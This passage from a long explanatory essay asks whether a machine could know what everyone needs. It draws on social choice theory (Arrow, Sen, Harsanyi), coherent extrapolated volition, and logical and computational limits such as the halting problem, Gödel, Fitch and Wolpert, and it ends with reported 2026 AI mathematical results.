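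Hirsch's critics think he applied the idea too widely. *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth* (2016) accepts that there can be only 500 chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, but points out that the number of companies in the economy isn't fixed and that employers in many skilled professions are always looking for more people. Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, called it a fallacy that growth only pushes up the price of scarce positional goods. Tyssedal, who defends the concept, agrees that supply is often only nearly fixed, so competition for such goods isn't strictly zero-sum. Technology can sometimes loosen the limit. A machine that copied a Vermeer atom by atom would satisfy anyone who wanted to look at the painting, though not a collector who wanted to own the only one.

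People can also compete in more than one ranking. If 1,000 people are ranked in ten activities, such as chess and singing, the top tenths have 1,000 places in total, which is enough for everyone if nobody takes two. But if skill at one activity is unrelated to skill at another, each person's chance of missing the top tenth in all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so about 350 people would get no place. A high rank in chess may also not satisfy someone who wanted to be rich.

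These objections imply that less of life is positional, but they don't change the arithmetic. Technology can't give all 900 people who fail what they want at the same time, though a machine could still know that all 1,000 want it.

### Values that conflict

Even people with no interest in rank can disagree about what matters. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1958) argued for what is now called value pluralism, the view that there are many genuine values, that they don't reduce to a single one, and that people sometimes have to sacrifice one for another. For example, a government can equalize workers' chances of being hired only by limiting employers' freedom to hire whom they like. Berlin thought that a perfect world containing every good thing was an incoherent idea, and that nobody could ever build one.

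The conflict can also arise within one person. A doctor who knows that her patient's treatment will probably fail may have to choose between being honest and being kind. On Berlin's view, either choice loses something of real value, and there is no common unit for measuring the loss.

In *Justice for Hedgehogs*, Ronald Dworkin (2011) replied that such conflicts often come from bad definitions. If liberty means freedom to do whatever you like with what is rightfully yours, a law against theft takes no liberty from the thief. This removes some conflicts between liberty and equality, but people who disagree about the tax rate will now disagree about what is rightfully theirs.

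If Berlin is right, there may be no fact about whether honesty matters more than kindness overall. In that case, as with the students' two bets, a machine that couldn't rank the two values would not be missing any knowledge. Pluralism doesn't prevent a machine from knowing every value that people hold and exactly where those values conflict.

### Three voters and no winner

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, found that voting sometimes can't settle people's disagreements, even when everybody has a clear ranking.

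Suppose a town of three residents receives a gift large enough to build one thing.

| Resident | Favourite | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Clinic | School | Park |
| Ben | School | Park | Clinic |
| Carla | Park | Clinic | School |

Ana and Carla prefer the clinic to the school, so the clinic beats the school by two to one. Ana and Ben prefer the school to the park, so the school beats the park. But Ben and Carla prefer the park to the clinic, so the park beats the clinic, even though it lost to the school and the school lost to the clinic. Whatever the town builds, two of the three residents would prefer the same alternative. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the order decides the result. Starting with the clinic against the school gives them a park, and starting with the school against the park gives them a clinic.

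Such cycles aren't especially frequent. Three voters can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, of which 12 produce a cycle, or about 5.6%. But the problem doesn't belong to majority voting alone. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule at all could turn individual rankings into a joint one, and listed conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states them formally, and in the town they come to this:

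| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings the residents have. |
| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. |
| Unanimity | If everybody prefers the clinic to the school, the joint ranking does too. |
| Independence | How the town ranks the clinic against the school depends only on how residents rank those two, and not on what they think of the park. |
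| No dictator | No single resident's preferences always become the town's. |

Arrow proved that when there are at least three options and at least two people, no rule meets all five conditions.

The proof uses the same cycle. A group is decisive if the town always follows it when its members agree. By unanimity, the town as a whole is decisive. Suppose a decisive group with at least two members is split in two. Everyone in one part has Ana's ranking, everyone in the other has Ben's, and everyone outside the group has Carla's. Both parts prefer the school to the park, so the town must too. If the town also ranks the school above the clinic, Ben's part has prevailed over everyone else, since only its members want that. If not, the clinic is at least level with the school and so must rank above the park, which only Ana's part wants. In either case a smaller group has prevailed on one pair of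 options, and by independence it will do so whatever anyone thinks of the third. A further step, from the same conditions, extends this power to every pair, so the smaller group is decisive. Repeating the argument eventually leaves a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

Arrow's theorem does not limit what a machine can know about individuals. The rule takes everyone's ranking as input, so the machine can know every preference in the town perfectly and still face the problem. Conflict between the three residents always prevents the machine from giving them all their favourite building, but it prevents the machine from knowing what people need only if "people" means the town as a single body with one joint ranking.

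That conclusion needs some care, because Arrow's theorem concerns rules that work for every possible set of preferences, while the machine only has to deal with the preferences people actually have. The economist Ian Little made an early objection of this kind, arguing that if people's tastes changed, there was no need to require the new joint ranking to resemble the old one. For one town on one day, acceptable rankings may exist, but there may be too many of them. Ana, Ben and Carla don't agree unanimously about any pair of buildings, so all six possible rankings respect unanimity, and nothing in their preferences favours one over the other five. If the machine named the clinic as what the town needs most, it would be presenting its own choice as a fact about the town.

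### Strength, compromise and bargains

Arrow's rule receives only the order of each person's preferences. Suppose it could also use their strength, measured from 0 to 10.

| Resident | Clinic | School | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Carla | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 17 | 19 | 12 |

Adding up people's values removes the cycle, and the school wins. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, John Harsanyi (1955) gave a theorem that supports this method. If each person and the society choose consistently under uncertainty, and the society is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone in it is, then the society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual values.

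The theorem doesn't supply the weights. If Carla feels everything twice as strongly as the others, her row becomes 14, 0 and 20, the totals become 24, 19 and 22, and the clinic wins. Her choices wouldn't reveal this, because they stay the same when all her numbers are doubled. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Harsanyi thought people compare satisfactions all the time, by imagining themselves in another person's position with that person's tastes.

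A machine with a detailed picture of both brains might do this better than people. It would still need a principle for deciding which state of Ana's brain equals which state of Carla's, and more detail about the brains wouldn't provide one.

Needs may be easier to compare than wants. In *Preference and Urgency* (1975), T. M. Scanlon imagined a man who would go without decent food to build a monument to his god. He wants the monument more, but others have a stronger reason to help him eat. If need depends on the harm of going without something, most people can see that a man with a failing liver needs a surgeon more than a man with a sprained wrist does. A machine could use such comparisons to partly rank different people's needs without measuring how strongly anyone feels. This helps less with the clinic and the school, where the harms are of different kinds and fall on different people.

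Preferences may also be more orderly than Arrow's conditions allow for. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, showed that majority voting works if the options lie along a line and everybody likes an option less the further it is from their favourite point. If Ana, Ben and Carla had to choose between spending one, two or three million on a clinic, and each favoured a different sum, two million would beat either of the others. Morreau points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that Condorcet's three rankings can't be lined up in this way, because an option in the middle of the line is never anybody's last choice, while the clinic, the school and the park are each last for somebody. Black's condition is plausible for budgets and speed limits but less so for choices between different ways of life.

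People who disagree can also trade. Suppose two groups have to make two decisions, and each group values getting its way at 10 on one decision and 1 on the other, but they care most about different decisions. If they toss a coin for each decision, each group can expect a total of 5.5. If each lets the other make the decision it cares less about, both get 10, without having to compare feelings or produce a joint ranking.

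The terms of a bargain, however, depend on what happens if it fails. John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed that two parties should choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over having no deal. If they are dividing £100 and each gets nothing without a deal, they split it equally. If one would get £40 without a deal and the other nothing, the first gets £70. A party can therefore gain by threatening to make the other side worse off if there is no deal. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on the long-run future, treats threats as a separate problem for a future that relies on trade and compromise. Trade also does little for positional wants, since two people who each care only about being first have nothing to exchange.

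### The prude, the lewd and the book

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that even a modest freedom to decide one's own affairs can conflict with unanimous agreement. His examples of such affairs included the colour of your walls and whether you sleep on your back or your belly, which he thought society should leave to you even if most people would prefer otherwise.

His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. In Econlib's account, Mr Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Mr Lewd enjoy it. Mr Lewd would most like Prude to read it and, failing that, would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

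Since Prude should decide what he reads, nobody reading the book is better than Prude reading it. Since Lewd should decide what he reads, Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. This is another cycle, so there is no best outcome. Sen's proof requires only that at least two people each have the final say over one pair of options, that society respects unanimous preferences, and that the rule works for any preferences and never produces a cycle. It doesn't need Arrow's independence condition.

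Prude and Lewd could sign a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't. Both prefer this to what they would do if left alone. But once Prude has the book at home, he would rather not read it, so somebody would have to watch him. The philosopher Robert Nozick rejected the way the problem is set up. He thought that rights remove options from society's list before society ranks the rest, so Lewd's right to read the book isn't a claim about which outcome is better. This protects both men's freedom but leaves them with an outcome that both like less than another. More recently, according to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung proved that the conflict can return even when the theory allows people to understand the same events differently.

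The difficulty comes from preferences about other people's lives. A machine that counted only what each man wants for himself could satisfy both, since Lewd wants to read the book and Prude doesn't. But leaving out Prude's opinion of Lewd's reading is a moral choice, and Prude would object that this opinion is among the things he cares about most.

### How much people disagree

These theorems would matter little if people mostly agreed. The largest study of whether they do is *The Moral Machine experiment* by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), who built a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes. In each of 13 scenarios, the visitor chose which of two groups would die. The groups differed in features such as size, age, sex, and whether they were crossing legally. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

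Visitors most strongly preferred to save people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of saving young characters was 0.49 higher than that of saving old ones, so visitors chose the young about three times in four. The researchers compared 130 countries and found three broad groups. One, which included Japan and other Asian countries, had a much weaker preference for the young, and another, which included many Latin American countries, had a much weaker preference for people over pets.

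The visitors had chosen to take part and were disproportionately young men, and they couldn't answer that the car should treat everybody alike. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) found that when people had that option, they mostly took it. The averages may therefore exaggerate how much people want the car to discriminate by age or sex.

The same website also collected answers to older dilemmas from moral philosophy. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five. On average across countries, 81% accepted diverting a trolley onto a side track where it would kill one worker, 72% accepted diverting it when the worker's body was needed to stop it, and 51% accepted pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop it. The order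 of acceptance was the same in all 42 countries.

People everywhere seem to find the same features of a case relevant, but that doesn't mean they agree on what to do. In the footbridge case they split almost evenly, even though the researchers had told everyone exactly what would happen. This casts some doubt on the hope that people would agree if they knew more. But we can't tell from these quick answers whether the two groups would still disagree after thinking about it for a year.

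### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful machine should act on what people would want after that kind of reflection. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A wouldn't help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known.

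Yudkowsky extends this beyond missing facts. The machine would model what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. If Fred wants to kill Steve only because of a hatred he hopes to outgrow, the Fred it models wouldn't want Steve dead. The machine would do this for all of humanity and act where the resulting wishes agree.

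He names three things that should make the machine more cautious. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are. Muddle is how much they contradict each other, as when someone will complain whether or not he gets a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wishes to the person as he is now.

When the machine combines people's wishes, strong ones count for more than weak ones, so the majority does not always prevail. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a mild, muddled one of 60%. It should also take less agreement to stop something than to make it happen. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine must leave the matter open, ask a programmer, or shut itself down rather than guess.

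In theory this avoids Arrow's theorem, because it doesn't require a complete ranking and uses more information than the order of preferences. If Ana, Ben and Carla still disagreed after reflection and felt equally strongly, the machine would find no agreement and would leave the question open. The town would have to decide another way or keep the money in the bank, which might be nobody's first choice. Using strength of feeling also brings back the problem of Harsanyi's missing weights. To tell whether the 10% outweigh the 60%, the machine needs a common scale for their feelings, and Yudkowsky doesn't provide one. He calls his measures ad hoc, and later in the paper he removes the rules about agreement from the core of the proposal so that a strong enough consensus could rewrite the procedure itself.

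A later statement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, limits the machine to whatever most extrapolated people would predictably want. For example, nearly everybody might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, without agreeing on much else. The proposal is easier to defend with this limit, but the machine then has less to know about what people want.

Sen's problem also remains unless people's preferences about each other's lives fade on reflection. Yudkowsky would first ask whether Prude wants his disgust at Lewd's reading to count, and Prude might say no, but he might also say yes. Yudkowsky acknowledges a worse possibility, in which 80% of humanity are still selfish after extrapolation and vote to exclude the other 20%. He declines to prevent this by writing a list of rights into the machine, because he expects he would get some of them wrong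 and would be imposing his own views on everyone else. He would allow at most a final judge who could look at the result and switch the machine off, but could not change the result.

Whether everyone can have what they want therefore depends on how far people's wishes would converge on reflection, which nobody has measured. Reflection might well weaken the wish to be first or to rule, since many people who have those wishes aren't proud of them. If the wishes remained, extrapolation would only describe more accurately aspirations that can't all be fulfilled.

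### Does everyone want control?

The economist Jakub Growiec argued in January 2026 that humanity's coherent extrapolated volition probably exists but that nobody can fully know it. People always have incomplete information, he reasons, particularly about what future technology will make possible. This limits their understanding of their ultimate goals as well as their power to achieve them. As technology advances, they steadily learn more about what an ideal world would look like, just as later generations saw what was wrong with the ideals of feudal times.

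If so, full knowledge of the volition can be approached but never reached. But the argument assumes that there will always be important technologies left to discover. If technology one day reached nearly every capability that physical law allows, this source of ignorance would mostly disappear. Growiec also mostly asserts, rather than argues, that the volition exists. The gradual widening of moral concern from the band to the nation to humanity is evidence of some convergence, but he is unsure whether it will last once economies no longer depend on human work.

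He thinks the evidence shows that people generally try to maximize control over the world around them, including nature and other people. They do this by surviving, gathering resources, using them efficiently and finding new ways to do all this.

If he is right, conflict is much more widespread than Hirsch supposed. People can all gain control over diseases at the same time, but they can't all gain control over one another, because any decision Ana makes for Ben is one Ben doesn't make for himself. Control over resources lies in between, since new technology can give everyone more energy, but Ana and Ben can't both decide what to do with the same unit of it. Two people who each want as much control as possible will therefore conflict however rich they become, while two people who each want enough to live well may not.

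Growiec avoids this result by how he describes the joint volition. It contains only what people want for everybody and can have without taking it away from others, which excludes the wish to rule from the start. This leaves humanity's shared control over nature, health and knowledge. As Growiec admits, these are all means that would be useful for almost any final goal, so knowing that people want them reveals little about which goal they have or what they need.

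People don't always want control, either. Degner and Sloan (1992), in *Decision Making During Serious Illness*, asked 436 newly diagnosed cancer patients who should choose their treatment, and 59% wanted their doctors to do it. Among members of the public who imagined having cancer, 64% expected to want to choose for themselves. Growiec could reply that handing the decision to an expert is a way of controlling the disease, but if giving up control also counts as seeking it, his claim rules out very little.

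He also suspects, though he says he can't prove it, that humanity's volition includes a refusal to hand over control, even to a machine that would use it well. If he is right, a machine that knew what people wanted would also know that they didn't want it to act on that knowledge.

### A world for each person

In *Personal Universes*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) abandons the attempt to combine people's values. He assumes that machines will be able to learn what each person wants, and suggests giving everyone a simulated universe that adjusts to their extrapolated volition. Ana's universe has a clinic, Ben's has a school and Carla's has a park. Nobody has to compromise, people can undo choices they regret, and if the machine running one universe fails, the damage stays inside that universe.

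Such a universe could even supply some positional goods. Yampolskiy allows a user to be a king whose simulated subjects look and act like people but feel nothing. This could give everyone who wants it the experience of ruling, but not power over other real people. A user who wanted that power might still think he had it, because Yampolskiy suggests making users forget that they are in a simulation. Philosophers have long debated whether someone in that position has what he wants. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, and thought most would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them.

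Private universes resolve conflicts over love and friendship less easily than conflicts over buildings. If the ill man's daughter wants to spend the spring with her father, a convincing copy won't satisfy her, and her father may have other plans. Yampolskiy lets people share a universe if they can accept a common set of values, and they can "divorce" later, but he concedes that a shared universe suits each of them less well. He also admits that some people may want to stop others from living as they choose, and might try to sabotage their universes. Mr Prude is a mild example, since a private universe in which nobody reads the book doesn't stop Lewd from reading it in his own.

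Fifteen years earlier, Yudkowsky had considered giving every individual their own wish, but rejected it as a starting point. He argued that people in separate worlds couldn't later agree to rewrite the rules that divide them, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent, whereas a collective procedure could still decide later to give everyone a separate world. Somebody would also have to decide who counts as an individual. If a baby's wishes were extrapolated without regard to anyone else's, the baby might not become a recognizable human being. Yampolskiy's scheme presupposes answers to these questions, and people who disagree would have to provide them.

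Still, his scheme shows that the needs reading requires little agreement among people. The machine keeps a separate account of what each person wants and never draws up a joint ranking. The scheme does need a rule for dividing the computers and energy that run the universes, which Yampolskiy lists among the unsolved problems. Plentiful energy would make the division easier, but it wouldn't help anyone who wants a larger universe than everybody else's.

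## Can everything be known? Limits from logic and computation

In the absolute version of the knowledge reading, the machine that treats the ill man would know every truth, including every truth about numbers, computer programs and itself. One truth that the machine can't know is enough to refute this claim, and logicians can find such truths without examining the machine.

A machine can know a truth without storing it. A pocket calculator, for example, can multiply numbers without storing a list of products. Arithmetic contains infinitely many truths, but a machine with finite memory might still work out any of them on demand. The proofs below address whether one machine could do this for every question.

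### The halting problem

A program that prints "hello" finishes, but one that counts upwards from 1 until it reaches a negative number runs forever. For other programs, it is harder to tell whether they finish. Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops when it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false. Anyone who could always tell whether a program stops could therefore settle this conjecture and many others.

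In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Alan Turing showed that no program can do this kind of job in every case. The modern version of his argument has five steps.

1. Suppose somebody has written a checker that takes any program and any input, and always correctly prints "stops" or "runs forever".
2. A program is a text, so a programmer can use it as an input, even to itself.
3. Write a new program called Contrary. When Contrary receives the text of a program, it runs the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. If the checker prints "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the checker prints "runs forever", Contrary stops.
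4. Give Contrary its own text. If the checker prints "stops", Contrary loops. If the checker prints "runs forever", Contrary stops. The checker is wrong in both cases.
5. So the checker in step 1 can't exist.

Contrary defeats only the checker it contains. A different checker could get Contrary right, but somebody could then write a new Contrary to defeat that one. Every checker therefore gets some question wrong, though no single question defeats them all. This refutes the absolute version, which requires one system that answers everything. Combining many checkers doesn't help, because the combination is itself a program. Faster hardware doesn't help either, because, as *The Singularity May Never Be Near* points out, no growth in performance makes an undecidable problem decidable.

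The main reply is that Turing's computers have unlimited memory, while real ones don't. A computer with *n* bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states. If it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps without stopping, it must have repeated a state, and it will repeat the same loop forever. A larger computer could detect this and so work out whether the smaller one will ever stop. Someone who cares only about computers that people can build may therefore not mind missing some truths about ideal ones. But those are still truths, and even checking real computers this way soon becomes impractical, since 300 bits have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states.

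The machine might also be something other than a Turing machine, the ideal computer of the proof. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, assumes that a Turing machine can calculate everything in nature. If he is wrong, some exotic device might answer the question for all ordinary programs. But an engineer could use the same device to build a new Contrary, and the argument would apply again.

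### What Gödel's theorem requires

Five years before Turing's paper, Kurt Gödel (1931) proved a related result about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the slightly stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, applies to every system that meets three conditions.

| Condition | What it means | A system that escapes |
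|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The system never proves both a statement and its opposite. | A contradictory system, which proves everything |
| Mechanical | A program can list the axioms and check the proofs. | A system that takes every truth about whole numbers as an axiom |
| Strong enough | The system proves basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers. | Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication |

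Any system that meets all three conditions leaves some statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove.

For systems that prove only truths, this follows from Turing's argument. A program could search the system's proofs one by one for a proof that a given program stops or a proof that it doesn't. If the system always contained one or the other, this search would be a halting checker, which can't exist. So for at least one program, the system contains neither proof. That program never stops, because if it did, the system could prove that it stops by listing its steps. "This program never stops" is therefore a truth that the system can't prove.

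A truth that one system can't prove may still be knowable. A mathematician can add it as a new axiom, and the enlarged system can then prove it. But the enlarged system still meets the three conditions, so there is another truth it can't prove. If a program chooses which axioms to add, the whole sequence of systems amounts to one mechanical system, and the theorem applies to that too. The theorem therefore rules out a single mechanical method that proves every truth about whole numbers and nothing false.

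John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, and Roger Penrose (1989), in *The Emperor's New Mind*, concluded that people can do something machines can't. They relied on the statement Gödel used in his proof, usually written G, which amounts to "this system does not prove G". They argued that a mathematician can see that G is true, although the system can't prove it.

The mistake is that the mathematician has proved only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true. Standard systems of arithmetic can prove this conditional too. To remove the "if", the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent, and mathematicians have been wrong about consistency before. Gottlob Frege believed in his axioms for arithmetic until 1902, when Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. If some program could generate everything a mathematician would ever accept as proved,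 the theorem would apply to the mathematician as well.

Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every machine in mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. His theorem doesn't establish which is true, so it can't show that machines will always know less than people.

### If every truth can be known

Frederic Fitch's *A Logical Analysis of Some Value Concepts* (1963) presents an argument against the weaker claim that the machine *could* learn any truth, even if it never learns some of them. Fitch got the argument from an anonymous referee, whom historians later identified as the logician Alonzo Church.

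The argument assumes that people and machines can know only what is true, and that whoever knows two things together also knows each of them. In the table, "somebody" includes machines, and *p* stands for any statement.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is possible to know any truth. | The claim under test |
| 2 | *p* is true, and nobody ever knows it. | Supposed for the sake of argument |
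| 3 | It is possible for somebody to know the whole of line 2. | Line 2 is a truth, so line 1 applies to it |
| 4 | In that case, somebody knows *p*. | Knowing both halves means knowing the first |
| 5 | In that case, nobody ever knows *p*. | Somebody knows the second half, so it is true |
| 6 | It is impossible for anybody to know the whole of line 2. | Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other |
| 7 | There is no truth that nobody ever knows. | Lines 3 and 6 conflict, so line 2 must be false |

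If every truth can be known, then somebody already knows every truth, or will at some time.

For example, suppose the number of hairs on the ill man's head at noon was even, and nobody ever finds this out. Then the statement "the number was even, and nobody ever knows it" is true. But nobody could know the whole statement is true, because anyone who learned the first half would make the second half false.

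Fitch's argument refutes the claim that every truth can be known even though some never will be. If the machine and everyone else miss even one truth forever, there is another truth that nobody could have known. The argument doesn't refute the stronger claim that a machine knows everything, because line 7 would then be correct.

Neil Tennant (1997), in *The Taming of the True*, replied by restricting line 1 to truths that somebody could know without contradiction. This exempts the sentence about the hairs, while the number of hairs remains knowable. Some philosophers find the restriction contrived. It saves a useful claim, because the exempted sentences are about ignorance and contain little other information about the world. But it doesn't save the absolute version, which has no exemptions. Another reply is to adopt intuitionistic logic, in which "every truth is known by somebody" doesn't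 follow from "there is no truth that nobody knows".

### No set of all truths

Patrick Grim (1984), in *There Is No Set of All Truths*, argued that "every truth" doesn't describe a definite collection that anyone could know.

No set can contain every truth. Suppose a set T did. For each subset of T, there is a truth about whether that subset contains the truth "snow is white". Different subsets give different truths, so there are at least as many truths as subsets of T. But Georg Cantor proved in 1891 that every set has more subsets than members. A set of three truths, for instance, has eight subsets, including the empty set and the full set. So there are more truths than members of T, which means T doesn't contain them all.

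Cantor's proof also covers infinite sets, and it works in much the same way as Contrary. Suppose somebody pairs each member of T with a subset of T and uses every subset. The members that don't belong to the subsets they are paired with form a subset too, so some member must be paired with it. That member would belong to this subset exactly if it didn't, which is impossible, so no pairing can use every subset.

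In *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (1993), an exchange of letters with Grim, Alvin Plantinga replied that knowing every truth doesn't require a *set* of truths. Mathematicians make claims about all sets even though there is no set of all sets, and a claim about all truths could work the same way. Grim answered that he could restate his argument without sets, and the two didn't reach agreement.

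Whoever is right, Grim's argument matters less for a machine that answers questions. Any question someone can type is a finite text, and there are only as many finite texts as whole numbers. An infinite set has more subsets than that, so nobody could ever ask about most of the truths in his argument. If "everything" means the answer to every question anyone could type, Grim's argument isn't an obstacle, but Turing's still is, because anyone with a checker could type the question about Contrary.

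### A machine inside the world it describes

Turing's and Gödel's results concern programs and numbers. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proved a similar result about knowledge of the physical world.

Wolpert begins by noting that observing, predicting and remembering share a structure. Somebody sets up a device, which includes giving it a question, and the device ends up with a yes or a no. He calls anything with this structure an inference device. The setup, X, and the conclusion, Y, are both features of the history of the universe, because the device is part of the universe. A device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, there is a setup that leads to a correct answer to "does it have this value?" in every possible history containing that setup.

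A nurse reading a thermometer fits this definition. If the thermometer works, she can ask whether the man's temperature is 39 degrees, or any other value on the scale, and get the right answer whatever his temperature is.

Wolpert proved that for every inference device there is some yes-or-no quantity it can't infer. Let Y be 1 when the device's conclusion is yes and −1 when it is no. The device can't infer −Y, the opposite of its conclusion, because a correct answer would require Y = −Y, which is impossible for either number.

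The problem can arise in an ordinary hospital. Suppose the ill man's daughter asks the machine whether he will get soup at one o'clock. A nurse will bring him soup if the screen shows "no" at noon, and won't if it shows "yes", so either answer will be wrong.

Wolpert's own example is set in a clockwork universe like Laplace's, whose laws fix the future exactly. In some possible states of this universe at noon, the machine's screen shows "yes", and the laws determine which states these lead to at one o'clock. Someone asks the machine whether the universe at one o'clock will be outside this group of later states. If the screen shows "yes" at noon, the universe will be inside the group, and if it shows "no", the universe will be outside, so either answer is wrong. More time to calculate wouldn't help, and neither would a program that already contained the correct answer. In what Wolpert calls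 a limited sense, Laplace was wrong to think that a sufficiently informed intellect could predict everything.

The result doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) adds that such limits would hold even for devices that could outperform any Turing machine or send signals faster than light.

Wolpert also proved that two machines can't both reliably predict each other's conclusions if neither machine's setup restricts how people can set up the other. If they could, somebody could set up machine A to match B's conclusion and machine B to give the opposite of A's, and the two would have to agree and disagree at once. Two such machines therefore can't both know everything.

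Wolpert also gives the main reply to his own theorem. He writes that these limits are unavoidable but often irrelevant, because people usually want to know about particular things, and for any single quantity, there is a possible device that can infer it. A second machine in the next room could predict the soup correctly if the nurse ignored its screen. The ill man's doctors want to know how he will respond to a drug, and displaying the prediction doesn't change how his liver responds.

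A patient who hears a prediction that he will accept treatment may refuse out of stubbornness. But most people who react to a prediction don't always do the opposite, and a machine can often allow for their reaction. Engineers routinely account for this kind of feedback when they design adaptive control systems.

### Questions that cost too much

A machine could answer some questions in principle but not in practice. Suppose doctors want the best combination of drugs for the ill man from a list of 300, and the machine can simulate his body perfectly. Each drug is either in the combination or not, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In principle, the machine could try them all and pick the best, but there are too many to try in practice.

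If the machine tests a billion billion combinations a second, the search takes about 2 × 10⁷² seconds, or 6 × 10⁶⁴ years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. In one year the machine could finish the search for a list of 84 drugs. Doubling its speed would let it handle one more drug, so finishing the full list in a year would require 216 doublings. At one doubling every two years, that would take 432 years of uninterrupted progress, even if physics allowed such a machine.

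This example differs from the question about Contrary because no rule of logic prevents the machine from finding the answer. The count also assumes that the machine has to try every combination, but a better method might not need to. For example, if the drugs never interacted, the machine could test each one separately and finish after 300 tests.

Computer scientists study this with a problem called satisfiability, or SAT. The problem is to decide whether a list of yes-or-no variables can be set so that a given set of conditions all hold. In an interview reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, Ryan Williams of MIT said that programs solve SAT problems all the time in practice, but that nobody knew a method significantly faster than 2ⁿ steps for the worst cases with *n* variables. Real problems usually have structure that a program can exploit.

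The exponential time hypothesis, from 1999, is that even a restricted form of SAT, with at most three variables in each condition, takes exponential time in the worst case. Hundreds of papers rely on it. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the hypothesis. According to Inc. Russia, the model found an algorithm that counts all the solutions in less than exponential time.

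OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are reviewing the proof with Williams. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) cautions that even a correct disproof wouldn't automatically speed up every practical task researchers had thought was hard.

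If the disproof holds, some searches could take far fewer steps than computer scientists expected. For example, if the number of steps grew as 2 to the power of √*n*, a search with 300 variables would take about 164,000 steps instead of 2 × 10⁹⁰. This formula is only an illustration, and a real algorithm might be much slower. Many limits on computing time rest on conjectures that a clever algorithm can disprove, unlike Turing's theorem, which no algorithm could overturn.

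Some limits on computing time have been proved, however. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that for chess on boards of any size, the time needed to work out who wins from a given position grows exponentially with the size of the board. A machine can still play extremely well without playing perfectly. Doctors could likewise settle for a combination of drugs that is nearly as good as the best, since such a combination is often much easier to find.

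Good approximations can also be hard to guarantee. Suppose a hospital wants to divide its patients between two wards to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. A fast method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division would. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage unless SAT and many similar problems also have fast methods. Most computer scientists believe these problems have no fast methods.

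OpenAI published a claimed proof of this conjecture on October 6, 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently nobody had yet understood it. The conjecture doesn't conflict with the claim about exponential time, because a method can take less than exponential time and still be far too slow to count as fast. The guarantee also concerns the worst case, so a machine might regularly do better than 87.8% on a hospital's actual patients.

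### What machines proved in 2026

In October 2025, OpenAI researchers claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, so the solutions were already part of human knowledge.

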